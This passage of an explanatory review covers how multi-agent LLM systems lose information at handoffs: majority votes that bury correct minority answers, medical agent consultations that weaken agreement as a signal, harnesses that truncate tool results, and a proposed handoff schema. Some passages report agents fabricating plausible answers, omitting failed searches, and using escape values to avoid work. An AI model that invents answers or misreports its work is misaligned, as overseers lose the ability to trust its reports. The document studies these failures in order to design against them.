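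AgentAuditor scored an average of about 3.2 points higher than majority voting across four ways of organising the agents and four question sets. It used 973 tokens per question, while the judge used 1,762. But the agents ran on small models, and the gain was smaller with stronger ones. On GSM8K, it was between 3.3 and 4.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and at most 0.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which already scored over 92% by majority vote. The method also can't help when every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree contains no correct branch to choose.

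### Correct minorities in medical teams

Medical systems often have agents play specialists who discuss a case and settle on one answer. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, checked how six such systems treat disagreement. They ran 14,400 cases, all multiple-choice questions about medical texts and images. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the discussion at fixed points for ten kinds of failure, including the suppression of a correct minority view.

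A wrong final answer counted as suppression only if some agents had given the right answer and the step that combined their opinions kept the majority's wrong one. In one case, an agent acting as a radiologist correctly saw that a patient's brain ventricles were enlarged, but two others read them as normal, and the system reported their answer.

The auditor found suppression in 5.11% of cases, counting each case once. The rate was just under 4% when a system first combined the opinions and rose to between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so the later rounds contain mostly cases that still have a minority view to suppress, which probably explains part of the rise.

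The overall suppression rate is also uncertain, and could be above or below the 5% or so that the auditor found. Zhu and colleagues had medical experts check 200 of the auditor's positive decisions and 200 of its negative ones, spread evenly over the ten kinds of failure. By the experts' majority view, 48 of the positive decisions were wrong, but only 6 of the negative ones. Since the auditor found no suppression in about 95% of cases, even a small share of misses could offset the false alarms.

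Minority views disappeared in these systems even though the agents explained their answers in prose. A unanimous vote could also hide disagreement in the explanations. In one case, three specialists all chose option E but relied on incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The coordinating agent described the conflict as a difference in terminology. In 5.48% of cases, the auditor found that the final decision ignored a contradiction like this.

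### Votes before and after discussion

Agreement among agents can help a system decide which answers to refer to a clinician, for instance by accepting unanimous answers and referring the rest. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement still works for this once the agents have read each other's views.

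Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, analysed a question separately and voted. A coordinator summarised their analyses in three to five sentences. Each agent then read the summary and voted again, and a last call to the model gave the final answer. The table shows the results on 1,272 questions from the US medical licensing exam. AUROC here measures how well agreement separates right final answers from wrong ones.

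| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous votes, before → after | 81.2% → 96.8% | 90.3% → 96.1% | 55.8% → 83.7% |
| Unanimous answers that were right, before → after | 89.9% → 84.5% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 79.9% → 70.9% |
| AUROC of agreement, before → after | 0.69 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.67 → 0.57 |

After the consultation, the agents agreed more often, but their agreement was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Among questions that ended in a unanimous vote, the final answer was right 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the model, if the agents had agreed 3–0 before the consultation, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had split 2–1. A receiver that saw only the final vote could not tell these two groups apart.

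The difference affects how many mistakes referrals to a clinician would catch. Suppose Qwen3-32B answers 1,000 of these questions, about 167 of them wrongly, and a clinician can review 200. Choosing the 200 at random would catch about 33 of the mistakes. Choosing them by agreement after the consultation would catch about 43, and choosing them by the first votes would catch about 85.

The earlier example of the three sensors helps to explain why the first votes contain more information. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and, like the sensors, are each right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Their votes then work out as follows:

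| Vote | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3–0 | 37% | 93% |
| 2–1 | 63% | 70% |

If the agents can talk and the outvoted agent always gives in, every vote becomes 3–0. Accuracy stays at 78%, because the majority would have won anyway, but nobody can pick out the 63% of questions that needed a second look. The third vote no longer provides separate evidence, since it only repeats the other two.

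Discussion would help if outvoted agents gave in only when they were wrong. In the same example, 81% of votes would be unanimous, 97% of those would be right, and the majority would be wrong in every remaining 2–1 split. On the US exam, however, an outvoted Qwen3-32B agent switched to the majority's answer almost as often when its own answer was right (72% of the time) as when it was wrong (76%).

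Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the explanation by replaying the recorded votes under different rules. When outvoted agents gave in at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, about as low as in the real consultations. When only the wrong ones gave in, it stayed between 0.61 and 0.68, even though just as many votes became unanimous.

In a further test on Vietnamese medical questions, AUROC still fell from 0.63 to 0.55 when the agents read each other's full analyses instead of a short summary, so the summary's brevity did not cause the loss. AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.57 when three different models replaced three copies of one model. Saving the agents' first votes would have preserved the signal without extra computation. All the models were open-weight and the questions were multiple choice, so the effect may differ for stronger models or open-ended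 cases.

The counts in *Minority Sentinel*, where models voted after two rounds of debate, fit this pattern. The majority was right in 511 of the 686 split votes, or 74%. Subtracting those 511 from the total number of correct answers leaves about 792 correct among the 1,068 unanimous votes, also 74%. After debate, a 3–0 vote was apparently no more reliable than a 2–1 vote. This calculation assumes, as He and colleagues do, that the majority was right whenever the outvoted model was wrong. If both were wrong in some splits, unanimous votes were somewhat more reliable than split votes.

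The consultation didn't make up for the lost signal with more accurate answers. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% on the US exam with the full procedure, compared with 86.3% when it answered five times independently and a program took the most common answer. Consulting only when the first three votes differed gave almost the same accuracy as always consulting, and took 4.5 to 7 model calls per question instead of 9.

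### Questions with no single right answer

The experiments so far had an answer key that showed whether the minority was right. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied a task without one. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, labeled 1,260 public comments on a US government proposal about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models recorded whether each comment supported the proposal and what its main argument was.

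All four models correctly identified whether a comment expressed support or opposition at least 92% of the time on a sample the researchers had labelled themselves, but they seldom agreed on the comment's main argument. One convenience store worker wrote that requiring a minimum stock of every product would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", while Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". Both labels are reasonable, but an official who saw only one would understand the objection differently depending on which it was.

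Najera and colleagues also compared free labels with a closed list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up.

| How the four models labelled a comment | Free labels | Closed list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same main argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

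The researchers conclude that the list suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. That is plausible, since a comment about both waste and small shops has to go into one category. But some of the disagreement with free labels was probably only about wording. The researchers grouped similar labels before counting, but acknowledge having no firm rule for how similar two labels had to be. Models that agreed on a category had not necessarily chosen well either, since their choices matched the researchers' own in only 41% to 70% of the sample comments, depending on the model.

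An alternative to a single label is to keep every model's label, with the model's name and a supporting quotation, and show them all to a human reviewer. In a trial with 40 comments, one reviewer labelled each comment alone, then saw the models' labels and changed 21 of the original labels. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea that a model had suggested, and nine expressed an idea that neither the models nor the reviewer had put forward at first. For one comment, a quotation that a model had picked out showed the reviewer that the original label was too narrow. The trial didn't measure whether the new labels were better, and one reviewer is too few to show how others would respond.

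The researchers hope to direct human attention to the comments on which models disagree. But with free labels, the models disagreed on nearly every comment, so the method would save little reading unless it also ranked the disagreements by importance.

Prose summaries of public opinion can lose minority views too. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models for this. In one part of the study, 1,000 people gave their opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed their lives. They also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The models then summarised the opinions. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person's view.

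People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores from every model. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When a program instead picked out opinions that were unusually different in meaning from the others, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of similar size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the gaps.

The gaps are small, though, and the scoring model's ratings correlated with human ratings at only about 0.48. People who felt they were in the minority also tended to write less clearly, saying, for example, that they weren't sure or that more data was needed. The vagueness of their opinions, rather than their unpopularity, might explain why a summary represented them poorly. The study does show that asking for prose is not enough to give minority views equal treatment, but it didn't test forms, so it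 doesn't show whether a schema would have done worse.

### The case for a single verdict

There are good reasons for a system to report only the majority's answer. Most dissent is wrong, at least on questions with known answers. In *Minority Sentinel*, the outvoted model was wrong about three times as often as it was right, and GPT-4o lowered accuracy even though it could read every argument. A human reviewer persuaded by a confident dissenter could make the same mistake.

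Reviewers' time is also limited. If checking a split vote takes five minutes, the 686 splits would take 57 hours. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could correct only 175 answers in that time, or about one every 20 minutes. That might be worthwhile for medical diagnoses, but probably not for sorting support tickets.

Whether reporting dissent is worthwhile depends on how often the agents disagree. In the medical study by Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B's first votes were split on about 10% of the US exam questions. Referring those questions to a clinician would leave an error rate of 6.0% among the rest, down from 9.3%. On the Vietnamese questions, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B would have to refer 59%, and more than a third of the answers it kept would still be wrong. Reporting that much dissent would overwhelm the clinician, and the sensible remedy is to use a better model.

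These arguments concern what to show a busy reader, and they don't justify deleting the votes. They are also weaker for the public comments, which have no answer key to show that "inventory waste" was the wrong label and "small store burden" the right one. An official therefore can't assume that the less popular reading is probably an error.

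## Observations of working agent systems

A majority vote discards the minority's answer by design. Working systems also lose information unintentionally, and experiments that compare a few chosen formats are unlikely to find these losses. Finding them requires a record of what each part of a system produced and what the next part received.

### Tool results cut at a fixed length

Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, kept such a record for an agent that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent reads traces of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and has to name the program or container (a packaged program that runs separately from others) that caused the fault. It calls tools, and the harness (the code around the model) returns each result as JSON.

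In 720 runs, the tools returned 11,189 results. The harness cut short 3,827 of them (34%) because they exceeded a length limit, which left each one as invalid JSON. The model had room for the missing text, since the largest prompt in any run filled only 5.75% of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once.

The harness kept the beginning of each long result and deleted the rest. A made-up example shows the effect of a cut at 40 characters:

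```
{"started": ["backup", "report"], "running": ["web", "database"]}
{"started": ["backup", "report"], "runni
```

The real tool always wrote its fields in the same order, so cutting its results short kept deleting the same fields. In the 742 calls whose results were cut, the first list reached the model 99.3% of the time and the second 4.7%.

A faulty program that started during the trace appeared in the early list, but a faulty container that was already running appeared only in the late list. The agent scored 40 to 55 out of 60 on faults in newly started programs and 0 to 24 on faults in containers that were already running. Sehgal and colleagues had previously attributed this gap to the limits of kernel traces.

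The tool's format included both lists, and the tool filled in both, so the message as sent would have passed a schema check. The same cut would also remove the end of a long paragraph, but the order of points in prose tends to vary between reports, while a fixed field order puts the same evidence at risk every time.

An average can hide a fault like this. In a separate set of 864 recorded results, the cut affected only 2.5% of calls, but it broke half of the calls that listed processes. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced it with a cut that removes whole rows and keeps every field, none of the results broke.

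The researchers also read the code that handles tool output in seven agent frameworks. Two frameworks cut long output by position, as the researchers' own harness did: langchain-core keeps only the first 500 characters, and smolagents deletes the middle of anything over 20,000 characters. Three don't shorten tool output, so a long result takes up space in the context window. Only a component for shell commands cuts according to the structure of the output, removing whole lines and reporting that it has done so. The survey shows that cutting by position is not unique to one harness, but it doesn't show how often the tool results builders get in practice are long enough to be cut.

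### Workers that passed on nothing

The diagnosing agent splits its investigation among workers, each with a step limit. In a separate campaign with 554 workers, 51% stopped exactly at their limit. Passing on findings was voluntary, and 98 workers (18%) passed on nothing. The stage that wrote the verdict could not distinguish these workers from ones that had found nothing.

Suppose one worker checked every network connection and found no fault, while another ran out of steps before opening the first file. If neither sends anything, the receiver gets the same blank from both, even though the first is evidence against a network fault and the second isn't evidence of anything. The count does not show how many of the 98 had something worth reporting.

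A form could help prevent this loss. Software can reject a handoff that lacks a required status, but it has no basis for rejecting one that lacks an optional remark. Sehgal and colleagues' own fix was to make the harness pass on recorded findings automatically.

A receiver can also mistake a message with little information for a complete one. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had supplied any substantive evidence.

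No one can detect every omission by reading the messages. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) reports an audit of 22 cases in which a planted piece of information disappeared before it reached the agent that was supposed to combine several agents' work. In 21 of them, the information appeared in no message because the first agent never passed it on.

### Restoring the faults on purpose

The match between missing lists and low scores doesn't prove that the cut caused the low scores. Sehgal and colleagues had added two new analysis tools at the same time as the repair, and those tools might have raised the scores instead. They therefore ran a controlled experiment, reintroducing one fault at a time while keeping the agent, model, tools and task the same.

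They wrote down their predictions first. One was that reversing the order of the fields would move the culprit's list into the part the harness deleted, so the agent would find the culprit less often. The table shows the results for culprits that started during the trace. The last three columns are medians per run.

| Harness | Culprit found | Tool calls | Calculations | Findings per calculation |
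| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaired | 14 of 15 | 53 | 18 | 0.61 |
| Long results cut | 15 of 15 | 68 | 32 | 0.34 |
| Long results cut, fields reversed | 15 of 15 | 76 | 36 | 0.31 |
| Fields reversed, nothing cut | 10 of 10 | 48 | 16 | 0.61 |

The prediction was wrong. With the fields reversed, the culprit was missing from every listing the model received, but the agent still named it all 15 times. The culprit was the busiest program in the trace, with 14% of all kernel events, so it appeared near the top of every sorted table the agent calculated, and truncation keeps the top of a table. The agent made 43% more tool calls and twice as many calculations to reach the same answer. The broken and repaired harnesses would have scored equally on a test that measured only accuracy.

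Sehgal and colleagues conclude that cutting information harms accuracy only when the agent has no other way to get the evidence. The interrupted programming jobs fit this rule fairly well, since agents without a note could reread the code, and the missing information mostly made them take more steps.

To examine a case with no obvious second way to find the fault, Sehgal and colleagues used a trace from a real deployment of 21 containers in which one service was short of processing time. The service had been running before the trace began and was one of five similar containers, each responsible for about 1.4% of kernel events, so it did not stand out in a sorted table. The listing was 33,370 characters long, and the limit was 6,000. Cutting it to fit left 30 of the 118 records in the early list and none of the 128 in the late list, which held the evidence.

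The agent then named the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the cut. The rule predicts a difference in this direction, but there were few runs. If the harness made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the six repaired runs about 12% of the time (20 of the 165 ways to pick three runs from eleven). All eleven runs also used the same trace.

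It remains unproved that the deletion caused the large gap in the original 720 runs. Containers that were already running may be harder to diagnose even with complete data, and three of the six repaired runs failed. The study also covers only one harness, one model and one kind of work. Anyone can confirm the deletion itself by replaying a recorded result through the same code, which produces the same broken output.

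### An interview turned into a knowledge structure

A system can also deliver a complete message but lose the distinction between what a person said and a model's interpretation of it. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025) evaluated a system called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"). One agent interviews a researcher about their work. A second turns the transcript into a knowledge structure, stored as JSON, and a third uses that structure to answer readers' questions.

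The structure was meant to include how certain each claim was. In tests based on five published computer science papers, however, it did not adequately separate stated facts from reasonable inferences and uncertain claims, and the answering agent presented all of them with equal confidence. For example, if an author says, "We tested only English, but I expect it works in French," and the structure records "works in English and French", a reader who asks about French is told without qualification that it works.

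Rafi and colleagues also processed one interview ten times and found that a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the structures. They varied the temperature setting between runs, so a product with a fixed setting might be more consistent. Some exact results also became vaguer, as when a stated accuracy of 94.3% turns into "high accuracy". JSON can store 94.3, so the extracting model caused that loss.

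When readers asked questions that the structure could not answer, the third agent made up a plausible reply 31% of the time. This resembles Usman's results with missing evidence, except that here the receiving agent did the inventing, and did it in prose. Rafi and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They used only 50 questions, and they did not compare the system with one that answers directly from the transcript, so it is unclear how much of the blurring the structure caused.

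### What a lead agent gets back

Companies that build agent systems describe heavy compression as part of the design. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent used 40,000 tokens, its summary would be 2.5% to 5% of that total. Most of what is left out may be dead ends and duplicated text, so the ratio does not measure how much useful information is lost.

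Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that a subagent is useful mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, because every extra token there competes for the model's attention. His argument draws on a single incident, but it is a fair objection to the idea that a handoff should include everything.

It is hard to know what to leave out of a summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive summarising can remove "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later", as happened with the notes in Liu's puzzle worlds. In a code review described in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that also matters to the subagent reviewing the architecture, and the lead agent has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on. After several such handoffs, Anthropic writes, critical details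 are "often lost or summarized away". Anthropic gives no figures, but a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of a design it recommends for most uses.

A handoff can include room for doubts. *Towards self-driving codebases*, by Lin, describes a system built at Cursor, a coding-tool company, in which hundreds of agents worked on a web browser. Each worker ended its task by writing a single handoff to the planner that had requested the work, covering what it had done and its concerns, findings and departures from the plan. The system ran for a week and peaked at about 1,000 code changes an hour, so handoffs with room for remarks are practical on a large scale. Lin did not measure what the handoffs omitted.

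Lin also found that when instructions list specific things to do, agents concentrate on those and give less weight to everything else. He was writing about prompts, but a schema is also a list of specific things, so it might also lead agents to neglect information that has no field.

Traces from other systems show what information may not reach a lead agent. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on batches of factual questions, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web itself. In the other, a lead agent had to send each question to a separate agent and received only its final answer. On facts from before the models' training data ended, both arrangements scored 77% on average. On newer facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating one 66%.

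In one trace, the lead agent asked for economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The searching agent could not open the page because of a policy against automated visitors, but its reply did not mention this. The lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. As with the silent workers, the receiving agent lacked a fact about the search rather than about the topic being searched.

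The lead agent also introduced errors. When asked about a new book called *The Calamity Club*, it assumed the book was a film and asked the searching agent for the film's release year. When a searching agent correctly dated another book to 2016, the lead agent overruled it and chose 2022. These examples help explain why instructing the searching agents to report failed searches brought only limited gains. That instruction doesn't correct a misleading request or prevent the receiver from rejecting a correct answer.

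Free text can also lose details such as exact field names. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), one agent gathered the requirements for a piece of software and described the work to a coding agent in two free-text arguments, "task" and "context". The coding agent saw no other part of the conversation. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the first agent had the name of a field that the software had to use but left it out of every message. A well-designed schema would probably have kept the name, because a form can easily require exact names.

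Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the rest scored 0.44. Some of that gap may arise because builds with more requirements are harder and more likely to lose one. The 9.9% is a minimum, because cases where the missing name reached the coding agent only after it had written the code are counted as the coding agent's errors.

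### Counting failures between agents

Several groups have tried to count such failures by reading records of runs and labelling what went wrong. An influential scheme from 2025, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. A handoff failure can belong to any of the three. A missing field is a design fault, a withheld finding is misalignment, and accepting an empty report is inadequate checking.

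People often disagree about where a failure began. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three trained annotators used categories derived from MAST and looked for the earliest step at which a repair could have helped. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of cases, and at least two did in 95.9%. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that labels assigned by language models also conflict, and that failed runs often finish without an error message.

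Even careful annotators can also misidentify the cause of a failure when the log records only what the model received. If the harness deletes a list before the model sees it, the agent appears in such a log to have overlooked the culprit, and an annotator would probably call this a reasoning error. Sehgal and colleagues could identify the deletion because their records kept the full result beside the text the model received.

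In the largest recent count, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,211 debates among agents that ended in a wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and reached a faulty consensus or decision in 83.4%. The first figure is less striking given how the debates were selected, since a group that recovered from its error would usually have reached the right answer and been left out of the sample.

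For comparison, they labelled 500 debates that ended correctly, using a procedure that concealed the outcome. Of these, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35% each. Premature agreement appeared in 20% of the successful debates and 71% of the failed ones. It is therefore a useful warning sign, though hard questions could lead to both hasty agreement and wrong answers.

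Pitre and colleagues came closer to identifying causes by changing one feature of the system and repeating the same questions. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that required several facts fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and it increased the suppression of correct minority answers. The agents ran on open-weight models and answered benchmark questions, so a company can't use these rates, or the 9.9% in *AppSci-Bench*, to estimate how often its own agents lose something at a handoff. To measure that, it would have to log both sides of its handoffs.

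## How to design a schema for an open question

In schema design, a question is open if the evidence does not settle it or the listed options may not include the right answer. "How many tests passed?" is closed, because anyone who reads the log will count three out of four. "Why does the fourth test fail?" is open, because the reviewer looked for the cause and did not find it. "Which team should handle this ticket?" is closed for most tickets, but it becomes open when a customer describes a problem that no team covers.

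Most messages answer both closed and open questions. The reviewer's two-field form reduced all the answers to the word "pass". A better form has short typed fields that a program can read for the closed questions, and space for doubt, reasons and objections on the open ones. The vendors' rules partly determine what a builder can put in such a form.

### Missing values under strict modes

A value can be missing for different reasons. dottxt's *optional vs null*, documentation from a company that makes structured-output software, recommends leaving out the field when nobody asked for the value and writing null when somebody asked but the answer is unknown. For example, a sales agent who sees a customer record with no phone number can then tell whether asking for it would be a waste of time.

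Few builders can rely on that distinction, because vendors treat missing fields differently. OpenAI requires every field to appear, so null has to cover both cases. Cohere requires only one field per object to be marked as required, and the rest can be optional. T_L2, a user on Google's developer forum, reports in *Make Structured Output not return null fields* that Gemini filled optional fields with null instead of omitting them.

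Anthropic allows up to 24 optional fields in a request, and up to 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. If a schema is too complex, Anthropic advises builders to make optional fields required and have the model fill in a default. A default is harmless in a currency field, but a default of "none" in a field called "known_risks" would look as if the model had searched for risks and found none.

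The safest design for all these vendors is to require every field, allow the value to be missing, and ask for the reason in the same place. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema, and suggests telling it to return empty values in that case. This works only if the schema permits empty values. In Usman's test, telling GPT-5.5 not to guess made no difference when every field was required.

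A field with a closed list of permitted values can be null only if the list includes null. OpenAI's documentation includes a temperature field whose type can be text or null but whose list contains only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, a value must satisfy both rules, so an ordinary validator would reject null there.

### Text beside structured data

Two open standards cover much of the traffic between agents and other software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how a model uses tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) governs how one agent delegates work to another. Both allow prose alongside structured data.

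According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool result can contain ordinary text and a separate block of structured data. If the tool declares an output schema, the structured data must follow it. Since July 2026 the protocol has accepted any keyword of the current JSON Schema standard in these schemas, so a schema can now include a rule such as "if the value is null, a reason is required".

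An A2A message consists of parts, each of which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools, so a receiver often can't find a doubt that the sender left out of the message.

Neither protocol's result format has a standard field for uncertainty or dissent. MCP's optional annotations record who a piece of content is for, how important it is and when it last changed. In *a2a_protocol_core 0.1.1*, a software library that implements A2A, a finished piece of work has an identifier, a name, a description, its parts, metadata and a list of extensions. A2A has task states for work that is waiting for input or authorisation, but these describe the sender's own task. A reviewing agent that has finished would report "completed"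 even if it concluded that nobody should merge the change.

Teams can add their own fields. For example, a company could define a key such as "com.example/dissent" under the Model Context Protocol's naming rules for custom metadata. But other companies' agents would have no reason to look for it, and the model might never see it.

That risk also applies to the two main parts of an MCP result, the text and the structured data. *Structured Content vs Content* (2026) surveyed the code of 19 open-source clients, the programs that pass tool results to a model. Ten clients pass on only the text, four drop the text if there is structured data, four pass on both, and one uses the structured data alone only when the text is empty. Suppose a stock tool returns the text "400 units, but the count is from March" and the structured data {"units": 400}. In the four clients that drop the text, the model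 would see 400 but not the caveat about March. If the caveat were only in the structured data, the model would miss it in the ten clients that pass on only the text.

Beno (2026), in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, found a worse case in the coding tool Cursor. When a result had no text, Cursor showed the structured data to the user but gave the model nothing, so a user could easily believe the model had read it. Cursor's staff confirmed the fault. When a result had both text and structured data, Claude Code and the desktop apps for Claude and ChatGPT, unlike Cursor, preferred the structured data. In May 2026, MCP's core maintainers deferred a proposal to clarify which part the model should see.

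For now, a caveat has to appear in both the structured data and the text. The simplest way is to make it a field in the data and copy the whole object into the text, which MCP already recommends for older clients. The problem is still limited to a minority of tools. The survey's companion page on servers, also called *Structured Content vs Content*, found that 19 of 22 popular servers send only text.

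### The reviewer's form, repaired

The reviewer could have sent the following message instead of {"status": "pass", "confidence": 0.8}. The example is invented, and this message adds a few new details to it, including the error message.

```json
{
  "tests_run": 4,
  "tests_passed": 3,
  "failed_tests": ["restore_backup"],
  "evidence": [
    {
      "finding": "restore_backup stops with the error 'archive not found'",
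      "where": "test-log.txt, line 88"
    }
  ],
  "failure_cause": {
    "missing_because": "checked_not_found",
    "tried": "Ran the test twice more and read the restore code"
  },
  "alternatives": [
    "The change may have broken the restore code",
    "The test machine may lack the sample archive"
  ],
  "would_change_conclusion": "If the test also fails without the change, the change did not cause the failure",
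  "recommendation": "On balance accept the change, but the failure is unexplained",
  "dissent": [
    {
      "who": "second reviewer",
      "position": "Merge nothing yet",
      "grounds": "Nobody has explained the failure"
    }
  ],
  "blockers": [
    {
      "action": "merge",
      "stop": true,
      "unmet_condition": "Someone explains why restore_backup fails",
      "who_can_clear_it": "second reviewer",
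      "allowed_meanwhile": "Run the test without the change"
    }
  ],
  "remarks": "Both reviewers relied on the same test run"
}
```

The program that merges changes needs one new rule: do not merge if "blockers" is null or if any entry has "stop" set to true. An empty list means the agent looked for blockers and found none, and null means nobody looked. The same convention works for "dissent", where an empty list means a second reviewer agreed and null means there was no second reviewer. Without this convention, a blank could mean either that nothing was found or that nobody looked, as it did when workers in Sehgal and colleagues' system passed on nothing.

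The cause of the failure is the value most likely to tempt a model into guessing. Its part of the schema allows two shapes:

```json
"failure_cause": {
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"value": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["value"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "missing_because": {
          "type": "string",
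          "enum": ["not_checked", "checked_not_found",
                   "evidence_conflicts", "question_unclear", "other"]
        },
        "tried": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["missing_because", "tried"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The agent must give either a cause or a reason for not giving one. The listed reasons call for different responses. Somebody should check if the agent has not, or ask the user if the question is unclear. The agent could still write "unknown" as the cause, and a program would treat it as a real one, so the receiving software should check for that value.

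Every field in the form is required, and only three accept more than one type, so the form stays within OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. Requiring every field also makes Anthropic's models write them in the order shown, with the evidence before the recommendation. No list has a minimum length, because a minimum encourages padding.

The table gives the evidence for each field.

| Field | Finding that supports it |
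| --- | --- |
| Test counts and names | Chu and Shen's decision-maker got 60 of 60 cases right from facts and 44 from probabilities |
| evidence | Checking figures against their source at every handoff removed most of Singh and Pawar's planted errors, but a field that says where to look is untested |
| failure_cause | GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions when Usman allowed escape values, but the list of reasons is untested |
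| alternatives | Untested |
| would_change_conclusion | Untested |
| recommendation | The word "probably" stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from approving any wrong request in Kwon's test |
| dissent | Votes cast before discussion picked out wrong answers better than later votes, but names and grounds are untested as fields |
| blockers | Restoring these details stopped every forbidden action in Sun and colleagues' replayed handoffs, partly because the executor had orders to obey an explicit blocker |
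| remarks | GPT-5.5 used a free-text field to write that it had no quote, where it could have invented one |

Nobody appears to have tested a form like this as a whole. The closest tested design is the structured note from KC and Budathoki, which did about as well as a free-form summary. That result gives little reason to expect the repaired form to beat a good paragraph when a capable model reads it. The form's main advantage is that the merging program can also read it.

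The form has no confidence field because nobody could tell what the old 0.8 referred to, and models' self-reported confidence scores poorly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A score would be worth adding if a program calculated it from the model's token probabilities, the builder had checked it against real outcomes, and its name identified the claim it applied to.

A program should fill in whatever it can, as KC and Budathoki's software did, so that the model cannot misreport it. In the repaired form, software could supply the test counts, the name of the failed test and the line of the log. It could also record the second reviewer's position before the two agents read each other's views, because an agent that has already yielded to the other no longer has a disagreement to report.

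If a model writes the location of the evidence, that location needs checking. A program can at least confirm, for example, that line 88 of the log contains the words "archive not found". Anthropic's built-in citations do not work with its JSON outputs, though the company describes another way to get structured data with a citation for each value.

### What a longer form costs

The repaired message has about 1,000 characters without indentation, compared with about 220 in the reviewer's paragraph and 37 in the two-field form. Some of the increase is new information, and some is field names and punctuation.

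A longer message can still save work. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the typical opening prompt was 7,200 characters with no note, 9,800 with a free-form summary and 10,000 with a structured note. Over the whole job, agents with the structured note processed 42% to 60% fewer tokens than agents with only the code, because they had less to rediscover. A longer message wouldn't save work for a program that sorts tickets into queues, since it has nothing to rediscover.

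Filling in a long form can also make the sending agent's answer worse, so it is safer to let the agent finish its analysis before it fills in the form, with a generous length limit. On Claude models, adding a field for the analysis is a poor substitute, because Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

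Boilerplate is a less visible problem. A model that has to fill in "would_change_conclusion" for every message can always write "more data", which gives the receiver no useful information. A caveat attached to every result is as useless as a confidence of 0.7 attached to every answer, and readers may learn to skip the field and then miss an important caveat. Letting the model leave the field empty helps, but the builder also has to check how often the model writes a caveat when there is nothing to warn about.

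An agent can also use an escape value to avoid work, because writing "checked, not found" takes less effort than finding the cause of a failed test. Usman's design controlled for this by including a version of the same posts with three visible replies that all pointed the same way. "Insufficient evidence" was then the wrong answer, so the control would reveal a model that overused it. The "tried" entry in the repaired form has a similar purpose. It makes the agent state what it did, which a program can compare with the log. Nobody has tested whether this makes agents look harder.

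Free text is useless if only a program receives the message, because the merging program will never act on an important remark such as "Both reviewers relied on the same test run". Anything that must prevent an action therefore belongs in a typed field, and a model or a person has to read the rest. If a system sends 1,000 messages a day and each remark takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes more than eight hours, so a builder might send people only the messages with a blocker or dissent.

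### Closed lists and source material

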